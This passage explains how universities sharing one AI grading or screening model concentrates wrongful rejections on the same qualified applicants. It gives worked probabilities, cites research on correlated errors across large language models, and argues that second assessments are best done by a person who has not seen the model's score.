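When many universities use one public service, they may also share one grader. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five universities, each of which screens applicants with a model that wrongly rejects 10% of those who are qualified.

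| How the errors are related | Chance that all five wrongly reject the applicant |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| All five models misjudge the same 5% of applicants, and the other errors are independent | about 1 in 20 |
| Identical | 1 in 10 |

The first figure is 0.1⁵. In every row, the universities make an average of 0.5 mistakes per qualified applicant. Sharing a model concentrates those mistakes on fewer people, who are rejected everywhere. No university could discover this from its own error rate.

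Using different models gives limited protection against errors, because models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between larger, more accurate models, even from different companies. In the British study of psychology assignments, a combination of three models did no better than the best single one because the models shared errors. Santelmo and colleagues found that no model scored above 60% on counting objects in images, so a university that replaced a grading model because it misread diagrams might find the same weakness in the next one.

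Universities that share a model may still see different errors if their rubrics and prompts differ, as the strict preamble at KAUST showed. Sharing also makes some faults easier to find and correct, because a department that discovers one can warn everyone else on the service.

Using the same model is most dangerous when one institution checks another's decision. If a rejected applicant asks a second university for an independent assessment and that university runs the same model, agreement between the two scores is weak evidence that the first was right. A person should do the second assessment without seeing the model's score first.
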